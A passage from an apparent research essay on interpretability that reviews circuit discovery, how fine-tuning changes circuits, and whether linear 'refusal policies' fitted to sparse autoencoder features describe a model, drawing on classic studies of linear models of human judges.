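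The same 72 heads also worked in versions of the model fine-tuned on other data. In two versions trained on arithmetic, the full models reached 82% and the 72 heads alone reached 72% or 73%. When the researchers searched these two models from scratch, they found circuits of about 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. So fine-tuning had strengthened the old circuit and added to it. On these figures, a method that traced data only to the original heads would account for less than half of the gain from fine-tuning. The problem of circuits left out therefore arises here even though the original circuit still works.

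Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that such tasks favour the conclusion that fine-tuning only enhances what is already there. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem that the models initially did badly on, including least common multiples and sequences. They treated each circuit as a graph, with units as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and tracked how it changed during fine-tuning. On three of the tasks, the edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes, relative to their initial numbers. The earliest layers hardly changed.

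A list of the important heads would therefore look much the same before and after training, although the model had improved greatly. Part of this contrast between stable nodes and changing edges comes from the method, which selects edges by importance and drops a node only when the circuit has lost all of that node's edges. The researchers also gave more trainable capacity to the layers where edges had changed most. Accuracy was on average 2.46% higher than with ordinary low-rank adaptation, which is modest evidence that the changed edges matter.

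The clearest case of a missing read-out concerns backtracking, when a model that is reasoning step by step abandons one approach and tries another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. They ran reasoning text through the original model and built a direction from its activations shortly before each point of backtracking. Adding this direction to the fine-tuned model made it backtrack far more often. Neither this direction nor one built from the fine-tuned model had any effect on the original model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so both models seem to hold much the same representation, but only the fine-tuned one uses it to backtrack.

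This is the case where b starts at zero. Pretraining text that strengthened the representation would not have influenced backtracking in the original model, but would have influenced it once fine-tuning had connected the representation to backtracking. The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active throughout the text, including places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. The study covers only one pair of models.

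Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the same idea on whole mathematical problems with nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair, they learned a small set of directions in the base model, one for each kind of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. They then let the base model write the solution, and wherever its next token differed from the one the reasoning model would have chosen, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which direction to add. The reasoning model therefore determined when to use skills that the base model already had.

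How well this worked depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, the combination recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the original and the reasoning model. In the largest of these pairs, the original model solved 69.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, the combination 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. For models distilled by supervised training on a stronger model's solutions, the paper reports a recovery of 11%. That figure seems to include a model that received both kinds of training, since the four purely distilled pairs average about 8% across the paper's results.

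Steering was applied to only 5% to 12% of the tokens in the successful pairs, so the directions are unlikely to have simply dictated the answers. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the combination perform worse than the original model. Choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The experiment shows that timing is most of what reinforcement learning added, but not what the timing depends on, because the reasoning model had to read along and mark every disagreement.

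The pair that Ward and colleagues studied is also one of the four distilled pairs, and for that pair the combination recovered almost nothing. Fine-tuning had reused an existing representation for backtracking, but that kind of reuse did not explain the gain in mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms, though they acknowledge that their search for directions may have worked less well on distilled models, which would give the same low numbers.

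*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that only the read-out changes. It models step-by-step reasoning as a sequence of hidden states that the activations switch between. In models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning models had more distinct states, with more clearly separated transitions between them, than the models they came from. Transplanting a reasoning model's dynamics into the original model improved the original's results on hard problems. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reorganises the activations globally. This may conflict less than it seems with the view that only the read-out changes, since a model that chooses its steps differently also writes different text, which changes all the later activations.

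### Data that selects a rule

Training data can also determine which of two rules a model follows when both fit all of that data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" To get this right, a model must follow the structure of the sentence and move the main verb's auxiliary. A model that just moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules give the same answer on every training question.

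The training set also included statements that the model only had to copy. The rule the networks learned depended on whether those statements contained centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt the main sentence as "who doesn't sing" does above. Without such statements, none of the 50 networks, each with a different random seed, learned the structural rule. When every copied statement contained a centre-embedded clause, the networks strongly favoured that rule. All the networks scored 100% on new sentences of the kind they had trained on.

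The data that determined how the model formed questions contained no questions. A target measured on sentences like the training questions would miss the effect of this data, because the two rules agree on all of them. The researcher has to measure the decision on prompts where the rules disagree, just as a study of refusal needs prompts where the model detects harm without refusing or refuses without detecting harm.

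Qin and colleagues found that the variety of the copied statements also affected what the networks learned. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than 5 distinct grammatical structures, the networks memorised those structures and could not extend the rule to new ones. With 50 or more, they reliably adopted the structural rule. Between 5 and 50, their accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules rose and fell repeatedly during training.

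The effect of variety is hard to express as a score for each example because variety is a property of the whole set. A sentence with a new structure has more effect when the set has few structures than when it already has many. Influence scores add up example by example, so they would miss much of this. Random seeds add a further difficulty. In some mixed datasets, networks trained on the same data with different seeds did not all learn the same rule. Among those that settled on a rule, some learned one and some learned the other, so the data only determined how likely each rule was.

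The evidence comes from the behaviour of networks on artificial grammar tasks with a vocabulary of 72 words, and it doesn't show whether each network contained one circuit or two. Earlier work on the same kind of task found that both rules can coexist in a network and compete. If that happened here, the copied statements might work by changing how much each circuit influences the output. Emergent misalignment could involve a similar change in how much influence each persona has, among personas that the model already represents.

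### Is a decision just circuits that nobody has found?

A sceptic could accept all of this evidence and still argue that decisions are nothing more than circuits. The read-out in the example consists of parameters in some set of units. If a researcher counts it as another circuit, the weighted sum gives 0.01 and 0.20, exactly the effects on the decision. Researchers could also trace data to the extra heads that Prakash and colleagues found and the changed edges that Wang and colleagues found. On this view, a policy is a summary of circuits that nobody has yet identified, and the two kinds of target differ only in their level of description.

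The derivation supports this view in principle. If the list of circuits is complete and the method considers all the parameters, training data has no influence on a smooth decision beyond its influence on the circuits. The strong reading of Habibi and colleagues' claim is therefore wrong, but their work does not depend on it. They acknowledge that earlier work had already shown that models can represent harm without refusing, and say their contribution is to link individual training pairs to the coefficients of a rule.

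The weak reading is more plausible. Tracking the contents of seven boxes took 72 heads, and refusal probably takes more. Each circuit's weight also depends on the prompts, so even a complete list of circuits would need new weights for each kind of request. A researcher with such a list could calculate the effect of a training example and still be unable to say in a sentence why the model now refuses. The fitted rule is less accurate but simple enough for a person to read.

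The sceptic's view also has a weakness, because it fits any result. Whenever the known circuits fail to explain a change in behaviour, the sceptic can attribute the remainder to an unknown circuit. The view is testable only if the researcher fixes a list of circuits and an acceptable error in advance.

A researcher could then slightly strengthen each circuit on the list, including the connections between units, and measure the change in the decision on a set of prompts. That change gives the circuit's weight. The researcher would next compute each training example's influence on each circuit, using all the model's parameters, multiply it by the circuit's weight, and add up the results. They would also compute each example's influence on the decision directly, then retrain the model without some of the examples to check which estimate is more accurate.

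In the example, a list that contains only the detector predicts changes of 0.01 and 0, so it misses the whole effect of the second training example. Adding the read-out removes the error. If the error in a real model also shrank as the list grew, until it was no larger than the noise in the estimates, that would favour the view that the difference is one of description. If the error stopped shrinking while a fitted policy kept predicting the results of retraining on new prompts, researchers would have a good reason to trace data to policies, at least until someone found better circuits. If both targets had the same error, that would suggest that the first-order approximation was the cause.

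None of the studies described here has made both sets of measurements on one model. The grammar networks would be a practical place to start. They have only four to six layers, so retraining them takes little compute, and the two rules they might learn are known in advance. Their unstable data mixtures would also show where a weighted sum stops working.

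## Can several circuits produce the same behaviour?

Splitting a decision into contributions from separate circuits requires a list of those circuits. If a network can produce the same behaviour through several sets of components, there may be no single correct list, and tracing data to one circuit can miss the data's effect on the behaviour.

Suppose a model answers correctly when its margin (the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one) is above zero, and two circuits each add 3 to that margin. A researcher uses attribution scores to find the training examples that built the first circuit, removes them and retrains. The first circuit disappears, so the scores were right about it. But the margin only falls from 6 to 3, and the model gives the same answers as before. The second circuit now sustains the behaviour, but the examples that built it would score near zero because the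 scores were computed for the first circuit.

### Two circuits with few connections in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. They treated the model as a graph with about 32,500 edges, each carrying one component's output to the input of a later one. Their main task was indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John".

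Their method learns an on/off switch for every edge without changing the model's parameters. It looks for a small set of edges that can solve the task alone and without which the rest of the model cannot solve it. The method then runs again with a penalty for choosing the same edges. To test a set, the researchers set the signal on every other edge to zero. This is stricter than the usual test, which replaces those signals with ones from a different prompt and so leaves much of the original information in place. They call a set that passes the stricter test a sheaf.

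They found two sheaves for the task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both gave the right answer every time. The sheaves shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers repeated the search on seven grammar tests and a task that involved completing the documentation of a Python function. Across these eight tasks, accuracy ranged from 91.3% to 100% and overlap from 5.1% to 11%. When they ran the search 20 times on the name task, the sheaves averaged 99.6% accuracy and had 11 edges in common.

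### How separate the circuits are

The penalty explains part of the low overlap. Without it, two searches from different random starting points shared 18.5% of their edges on the name task and up to 26.4% on the others. Overlap also depends on the criterion for success, because fewer circuits seem to meet a stricter one. With Edge Pruning, an earlier search method, the lowest overlap between runs on the name task was 6.4% when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

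The sheaves also share many components. The overlap was 49% to 93% across the nine tasks, partly because each sheaf contained more than half of the components. This weakens the threat to data attribution, because training changes parameters, which belong to components, not edges. Two sheaves with different edges can therefore depend on many of the same parameters.

The second sheaf also does not act as a backup for the first. When the researchers removed the first sheaf's edges, the model was right only 46% of the time, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or other parts of the model interfere with the second sheaf once the first is removed.

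Some evidence suggests that shared edges are essential. Chen, Jin and colleagues compared many sheaves and found a chain of three edges that runs from the input through the first block of neurons and one late attention head to the output. This chain alone was 86.7% accurate. Removing all three edges from the full model cut accuracy to 31.2%, while removing any one left it at 99.8% or more. They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But when they banned all three, the search found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy on the full task.

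It succeeded only when they split the prompts into two templates, one where the answer is always the first name mentioned and one where it is always the second. A circuit for a single template could therefore work by position, without detecting which name was repeated, so these sheaves may be solving an easier task.

### Why many circuits can pass the same test

The paper also argues mathematically that different circuits can have almost the same effect. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first and last together give 5, and so do the middle two. Thousands of edges allow an enormous number of circuits, and if there are more circuits than distinguishable totals, at least two must have almost the same total. Under a further counting condition, the two can also have few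 edges in common.

This argument shows only that two circuits can agree with each other. Their faithfulness, meaning their agreement with the full model, is a separate assumption. The argument also weakens as the test set gets larger, because the number of distinguishable totals grows exponentially with the number of prompts. It also assumes that the components' contributions add up, although one component can change what another does.

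Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly.

They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a sequence of logic gates. An interpretation passed if every neuron's activations matched the values of the gate assigned to it. On average, each circuit had 535.8 passing interpretations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could implement them. A match required that changing the neurons have the same effect as changing the matching step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for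 each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, though Méloux and colleagues note that their networks are very different from language models. Circuits that differ by a single connection are also counted separately, so the totals don't show how many distinct ways of computing XOR the network contains.

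One response is to accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. By that standard, several circuits or several fitted policies can be acceptable at once.

### Different wiring, same computation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes a mechanism from a circuit. A mechanism is the organisation inside the model that produces a behaviour. A circuit is one way to describe it, so two circuits can describe the same mechanism.

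In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether several circuits can produce the copying that induction heads perform. Niu also co-wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. The team used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew prompt tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed control. Three searches for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

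The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges the search selected for one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same band also produced different circuits that worked equally well.

A test that cannot detect real differences would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their method on small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, they first confirmed by disabling components that the two rules used different parts of the network, and their method then detected the difference. On the Pythia models, it could still have missed differences below about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, and it did not examine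 individual features within a component.

Part of the variety in circuits comes from the methods used to find them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits from a popular gradient-based method, EAP-IG, change when researchers resample the prompts, and change more in larger models. It suggests that several circuits may fit the same behaviour, but cannot rule out that the changes come from a few borderline edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reduced the instability with a modified method, CEAP, without making the circuits noticeably less accurate. On image models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reached more than 95% overlap between circuits found with different random seeds.

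Better methods will not remove all of the variety in circuits, because a model can use different circuits for prompts that researchers group as one task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found this for different sentence templates. The usual procedure cannot detect the difference because it averages the scores of all the prompts and returns a single circuit, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out. That circuit could mix two computations, and the training data traced to it could mix the sources of both.

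### Components that change roles during training

A behaviour can also move between components during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began copying the correct name on the name task after about 4 billion tokens, and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which raised the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, stopped doing this late in training, while a head in a later layer took over. Performance on the tasks did not fall.

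The researchers then checked whether the algorithm for the name task had changed. In their analysis, some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. At checkpoints throughout training, in models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they measured how much of the effect at each step of the algorithm passed through the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it changed little when individual heads changed roles.

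A score traced to the layer 4 head at 20 billion tokens would therefore be little help in understanding the finished model, even though the algorithm had persisted. The evidence for a stable algorithm covers only one simple task and one family of models. A share of 50% is also compatible with other components contributing substantially at some steps.

### Agreement with circuits found by hand

If circuits were largely arbitrary, an automated search would be unlikely to find the same components that people had already identified. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small while keeping the output close to the full model's. Khadka trained the agent on 12 variants of three tasks, then froze it and applied it to seven new tasks. For six of these, earlier researchers had identified components by hand.

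| New task | Components found by hand that the agent's circuit included |
|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 7 of 7 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 11 of 12 |
| Completing an acronym | 7 of 8 |
| Simple true/false reasoning | 5 of 5 |
| Reasoning about opposite statements | 9 of 9 |
| Multiple choice | 3 of 3 |

In Khadka's study, the agent's circuits included 42 of the 44 known components. Removing these circuits destroyed the behaviours, and random circuits of the same size did not reproduce them. However, the agent's circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges in a model with only 158 components, so they may have included the known heads because they included most of the model's components. The random control did not test this, because it measured how well random circuits reproduced the output and not how many known components they included.

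The methods agreed less on edges. For the "he" or "she" task, three methods found circuits of 67, 100 and 390 edges that all met the same standard of closeness to the full model. Khadka also had to exclude induction, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small was so spread out that the search would have needed about 16,000 candidate edges. Induction heads are easy to identify, but the behaviour they support seems to depend on much more of the network than those heads.

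### Measuring the shared mechanism

A researcher could therefore trace data to a function that several components share instead of to one head. For induction, the attribution target could be the sum of all the induction heads' contributions to the correct next token, with gradients taken with respect to all the model's parameters. Suppose an edit to the training data lowers one head's contribution from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises another's from 0.3 to 0.5. A target on the first head alone would show a loss of 0.2, but the sum would not change. Tigges and colleagues followed a circuit's function through training in this way, by summing how strongly its heads performed that function.

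Summing influence across heads should matter most where the heads compensate for each other. Chen and colleagues, who developed Mechanistic Data Attribution, found that text influential for one induction head is also influential for others, so ranking text by its influence on one head may often be close enough to ranking it by the sum.

When a behaviour's components are unknown, the quantity its circuits share could be a direction. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits of sparse autoencoder features for sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B from two random draws of examples. The circuits shared 58% of their edges, but the directions obtained by averaging their features had a cosine similarity of 0.97. According to the paper, this is expected because an average does not depend much on which edges a circuit contains. Two draws are also a small test. Still, a target based on that direction would probably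 rank training data more consistently than one based on the edges.

A shared target can still be too narrow or too broad. A sum over induction heads leaves out copying by other components, while accuracy on repeated sequences includes all copying but measures the behaviour and does not identify the mechanism. A shared mechanism can also serve several behaviours. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a group of components that tracks how much length remains, which models use both to predict where a quoted tweet ends and to format tables in plain text. Training data that strengthened this group could change both behaviours, so a researcher interested in one would also have to measure the other.

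## Does a fitted policy describe the model or only predict it?

Habibi and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of 75 features to Llama's refusals. If the sum predicts the refusals well, the features carry information about when the model refuses, but the model may not decide by adding up those features with those weights. This matters for tracing training data, because a training example can change the fitted weights without changing anything the model uses to decide.

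### Linear models of human judges

Psychologists met the same problem when they studied clinicians. They gave a judge numerical information about a set of people, recorded the judge's ratings, and used regression to find the weighted sum that best reproduced them. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes one such study, in which judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rated the same people again some days later. For one judge, the weighted sum correlated at 0.948 with the ratings, while the judge's reliability across the two occasions was only 0.876.

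Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. His example was a judge whose ratings fit X + Y, where X and Y are two positive scores. The ratings fit √(X² + 2XY + Y²) equally well, because the two formulas are always equal. No set of ratings can show which calculation the judge performs, if either. He borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy to describe this. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so their shared chemical formula describes each correctly but incompletely.

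He also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information according to their importance. The judge whose ratings the weighted sum predicted almost perfectly divided the points in a way that disagreed noticeably with the regression on three of the nine. A second judge, whose ratings the sum predicted less well (0.829), agreed closely with the regression. In these two cases, a better fit did not bring better agreement. People may be wrong about their own reasoning, though, so the points don't show which description is right.

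Another psychologist in the paper described a complicated method for judging sociability from eight personality scores, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and only when both were extreme. Hoffman's model with those interactions had a correlation of 0.88 with the psychologist's judgements, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. The correlations don't show whether the psychologist overestimated the method's complexity, as Hoffman suspected, or the sum approximated a complicated process well.

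### Why wrong weights can predict well

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, gave a reason to expect such imitation. Earlier studies had found that a linear model of a judge often predicted the real outcome better than the judge did. Dawes had argued that the model captured the judge's valid principles and left out effects such as fatigue and boredom. He then tested this explanation by building 10,000 models for each prediction task, using random weights with the correct signs in place of the judge's weights.

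| Average correlation with the real outcome | Judges | Rules fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
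| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than the judges' weights in two of the five tasks, about as well in two others and worse in the ellipse task. Equal weights did better than both in every task. Dawes withdrew his explanation. The rules' accuracy came mostly from the choice of inputs and the direction of each one, so a rule's success was little evidence that its weights had captured a judge's expertise.

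The ellipses are the clearest example, because the experimenters set the values themselves. Each ellipse had a size, an eccentricity and a greyness, and its value was the sum of the three pairwise products of these dimensions. An equally weighted sum of the dimensions still had a correlation of 0.97 with the values, even though it was not the rule that produced them.

Dawes gave several reasons for this. A weighted sum approximates many rules in which more of an input always pushes the result the same way, whatever the other inputs are. Noise in the inputs makes even an "and" rule look more like a sum, because it rounds the sharp corner in the rule's boundary into a gentle curve. Predictions also change little when the weights are somewhat wrong. In one of his examples, the best rule gives two of four inputs twice the weight of the others, and a mistaken rule doubles the wrong two. If the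 inputs are uncorrelated, the two rules' predictions correlate at 0.80. If the inputs within each pair that push the same way had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the predictions would correlate at 0.93.

Birnbaum (1976) raised a related objection to research on people's intuitive statistical judgements. He argued that correlations of fit can mislead when the additive model is used both as a theory of the mind and as a statistical tool, as it was in much of that research. A high correlation may reflect how flexible weighted sums are rather than how people think.

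### How well the refusal policy predicts

The debate about judges concerned rules that predicted well, but the refusal policy predicts less well. A useful baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, which requires no features.

| Prompts | Fitted rule, on held-out prompts | Always guessing the more common outcome | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,326 harmful | 67.3% | 62.6% | 4.7 |
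| 3,986 harmful, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% | 13.9 |
| 5,000, half harmful and half harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% | 1.6 |

The rule clearly captures something about which harmful prompts the model refuses. On the mixed set, however, the gain of 1.6 points amounts to about 16 of the 1,000 held-out prompts, roughly what chance variation in the test sample could produce.

The simple rule "refuse if the prompt is harmful" does much better there than the fitted rule. The model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and answered 98.8% of harmless ones, so the simple rule would be right about 81% of the time. The paper does not make this comparison, which is a little unfair because the simple rule uses labels that the fitted rule never receives. But Habibi and colleagues chose the 75 features because their activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, so a rule with good access to that difference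 should come closer to 81% than to 70%.

Part of the trouble may be that the regression is fitted to the log-probability of "I can't" but judged on whether the model refused. On a balanced sample, this log-probability had an AUROC of 0.764, meaning it was higher for a random refused prompt than for a random answered one 76.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the values in both groups were normally distributed with equal variance, even a rule that predicted the log-probability perfectly would classify only about 69% of a balanced sample correctly.

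That AUROC is hard to reconcile with the phrase's coverage of about 88% of refusals. If the log-probability ranked all of those refusals above every answered prompt and ranked the remaining 12% at random, the AUROC would be 0.94. Some answers may begin with "I can't" before complying, which would lower the AUROC, but the gap is large. Like the very low thresholds, it raises doubt about whether the log-probabilities used for the regression were measured correctly.

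### What the negative weights mean

Habibi and colleagues interpret the negative weights as gaps in the model's safety training. As support, they report that the model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts that most strongly activated the feature for requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, compared with a baseline of 42.9%. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the regression, but the source of the baseline is unclear. The baseline matches neither the 62.7% refusal rate for harmful prompts nor the 32.0% rate for all 11,000 prompts.

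The regression itself is weaker evidence for this reading because it has no intercept, so the weights must also account for the average log-probability. The following example is not from the paper and ignores the slight shrinkage from the ridge penalty.

Suppose that the log-probability of refusal is −26 on violent requests and −30 on all others, and that the refusal threshold is −28. One feature has an activation of 1 on violent requests and 0 elsewhere. Another has an activation of 1 on every prompt, so it cannot affect which ones the model refuses. A regression with an intercept sets the intercept to −30, the violence feature's weight to +4 and the always-active feature's weight to 0. Without an intercept, the always-active feature gets a weight of −30. Anyone who reads negative weights as reasons to comply would then conclude that this irrelevant feature is the main reason the model answers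 anything.

A feature that marks refusals can also get a negative weight. If we replace the always-active feature with one that is active only on non-violent requests, the violence feature gets a weight of −26 and the other gets −30. The model refuses every prompt on which the violence feature is active, yet that feature's weight has the sign that the paper labels "predicts compliance". We can tell that the feature predicts refusal only by comparing its weight with the other one.

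The actual rule has 75 features that overlap in complicated ways, so the effect on any one weight is unknown. The problem does affect how Habibi and colleagues explain individual decisions. For the request for a story about people with a genetic mutation, Habibi and colleagues describe the pressure to comply as overwhelming the refusal signal, because the positive contributions add up to 3.93 and the negative ones to −35.02. But the threshold is −27.95, so negative contributions outweigh positive ones by almost 28 even for a prompt exactly on the borderline. The explanation needs to account for the small difference of about 3 that puts this prompt below the threshold.

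They attribute some of the other negative weights to features that respond to unrelated topics. One feature is active on requests about conspiracy theories and also on harmless requests for email subject lines. They argue that the harmless uses pull its single weight towards compliance. But the weight is −1.85 when the fitting set includes harmless prompts and −1.90 when every prompt is harmful, so harmless emails can't be the explanation unless many of the harmful prompts also concern emails. A missing intercept could explain the weight, since it would affect both sets.

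The largest positive weight in five of the six fits belongs to a vague feature for general informational requests. Higher activity in this feature correlates with fewer refusals in the raw data (−0.209), but its weight in the fit to 5,326 harmful prompts is +5.12. Habibi and colleagues treat this as a side effect of ridge regression, in which the feature offsets the large negative weights. Hoffman had shown that ordinary regression can do the same. In his example, one piece of information is uncorrelated with the judgements but has a correlation of 0.707 with another piece that does matter. The first piece gets a weight of −0.566, and would get the same weight if the judge had never seen it.

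The researchers treat the large positive weight as a correction inside the regression and many of the negative weights as facts about the model. Either reading may be right for a given feature, but we can't tell which from the weights alone. Refusal rates like those for the religious and ethnic feature would help, as would refitting the rule with an intercept. Subtracting the average from each feature and from the log-probabilities before fitting is equivalent to adding an intercept, and the derivation of ΔW still works on the centred data.

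### Different weights, similar predictions

Even with an intercept, overlapping features would leave the weights uncertain. Suppose a network has one feature for weapons and one for violence, and the two are usually active together. The table gives three rules that add up to a refusal score, and a score above 5 means refusal.

| Request | Weapons | Violence | 2 × weapons | 2 × violence | 5 × weapons − 3 × violence |
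|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Caption for a museum's swords | 3 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 15.0 |

All three rules answer the first two requests and refuse the next two, and their scores on these four never differ by more than 0.6. One rule gives no weight to violence, another gives no weight to weapons, and the third counts violence as a reason to comply. The museum caption distinguishes the rules because it contains one of these features without the other.

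Ridge regression returns a single answer in such cases because its penalty favours small weights. Here it would give each feature a weight of about 1, but those weights result from the penalty and are not evidence of how the network uses the features.

The refusal policy probably contains many such overlaps. At least nine of its features have labels about office email and paperwork, with weights between −1.16 and +0.37 in the fit to 5,326 harmful prompts. The paper does not report how strongly these features correlate.

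If overlaps matter, the weights should change when the prompts change. Habibi and colleagues tested this by fitting the rule to six sets of prompts. The two large sets of harmful prompts gave very similar weights, with 96% of the signs in agreement, but these sets share most of their prompts. Between random sets of 2,000 harmful prompts, 77% to 80% of the signs agreed. Two rules that each had as many negative weights as the one fitted to the largest set would agree on about 57% of the signs by chance. The lists of the five largest weights overlapped by 25% to 67%.

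| Feature label | 5,326 harmful prompts | 3,986 harmful prompts | 5,000 mixed prompts | 2,000 harmful prompts (one random set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterising religious and ethnic groups | −3.14 | −2.78 | −2.42 | −4.27 |
| Systemic harm and discrimination | −2.58 | −2.56 | −2.14 | −2.33 |
| General harmless enquiries | −0.14 | −0.68 | +3.46 | −1.67 |
| Copyright permission | +1.42 | +0.92 | −1.84 | +0.66 |
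| Avoiding risks and verifying information | −1.23 | −1.07 | +1.07 | +0.19 |
| Illicit finance and fraud | +0.52 | +1.55 | +1.23 | −1.07 |

Some weights are stable, while others change sign. The first two rows are the strongest evidence that the stable weights are more than accidents of sampling. The sign changes affect data attribution, because a training pair's influence score multiplies each change in a weight by the weight itself. If a pair raises the copyright weight, that increases its score under the rule for harmful prompts and decreases it under the rule for mixed prompts.

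Too little data is not an obvious cause. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives a guideline of 15 to 20 observations per input for fitted weights to predict new cases better than equal weights. Even the sets of 2,000 prompts have more than 20 prompts per feature. But this guideline is for prediction, and weights can predict well with far less data than they need to be stable enough to interpret.

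The scale of the inputs can matter too. Dawes describes a study in which 77% of loan officers predicted bankruptcies better than the linear models fitted to them. Another researcher reanalysed the data after rescaling the financial ratios, which had very skewed distributions, and 72% of the models then did better than the officers. Sparse autoencoder features are similarly skewed, since most are inactive on any given token. Habibi and colleagues used the raw activations, and nobody has checked how much the weights depend on this choice.

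### When familiar prompts give way to new ones

Rules that agree on familiar data can disagree on new data, as the museum caption shows. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on code completion and on artificial tasks, including languages of balanced brackets. They simplified the networks' internal representations with methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering, and compared each simplified network with its original.

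The simplified versions matched the originals better on data like the training data than on tests that required systematic generalisation. In some cases the original network handled the new data correctly and the simplified version failed. In others the simplified version did better than the original, which is an equally serious failure because a researcher who studied it would credit the network with a more general rule than it has.

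*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of how this happens. A small network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of its representations (the two directions along which they vary most), the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. The two-component version would have passed any test that depended only on the easy feature.

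These simplified models came from the networks themselves, with some of the internal detail removed. The refusal policy is further from the original network, since it takes 75 features from one layer and replaces everything after that layer with a sum. It would be surprising if it generalised better than they do. Habibi and colleagues held out a fifth of each set of prompts for testing, but those prompts come from the same pool as the rest, so the published accuracies don't measure how well the policy predicts refusals on other kinds of prompt.

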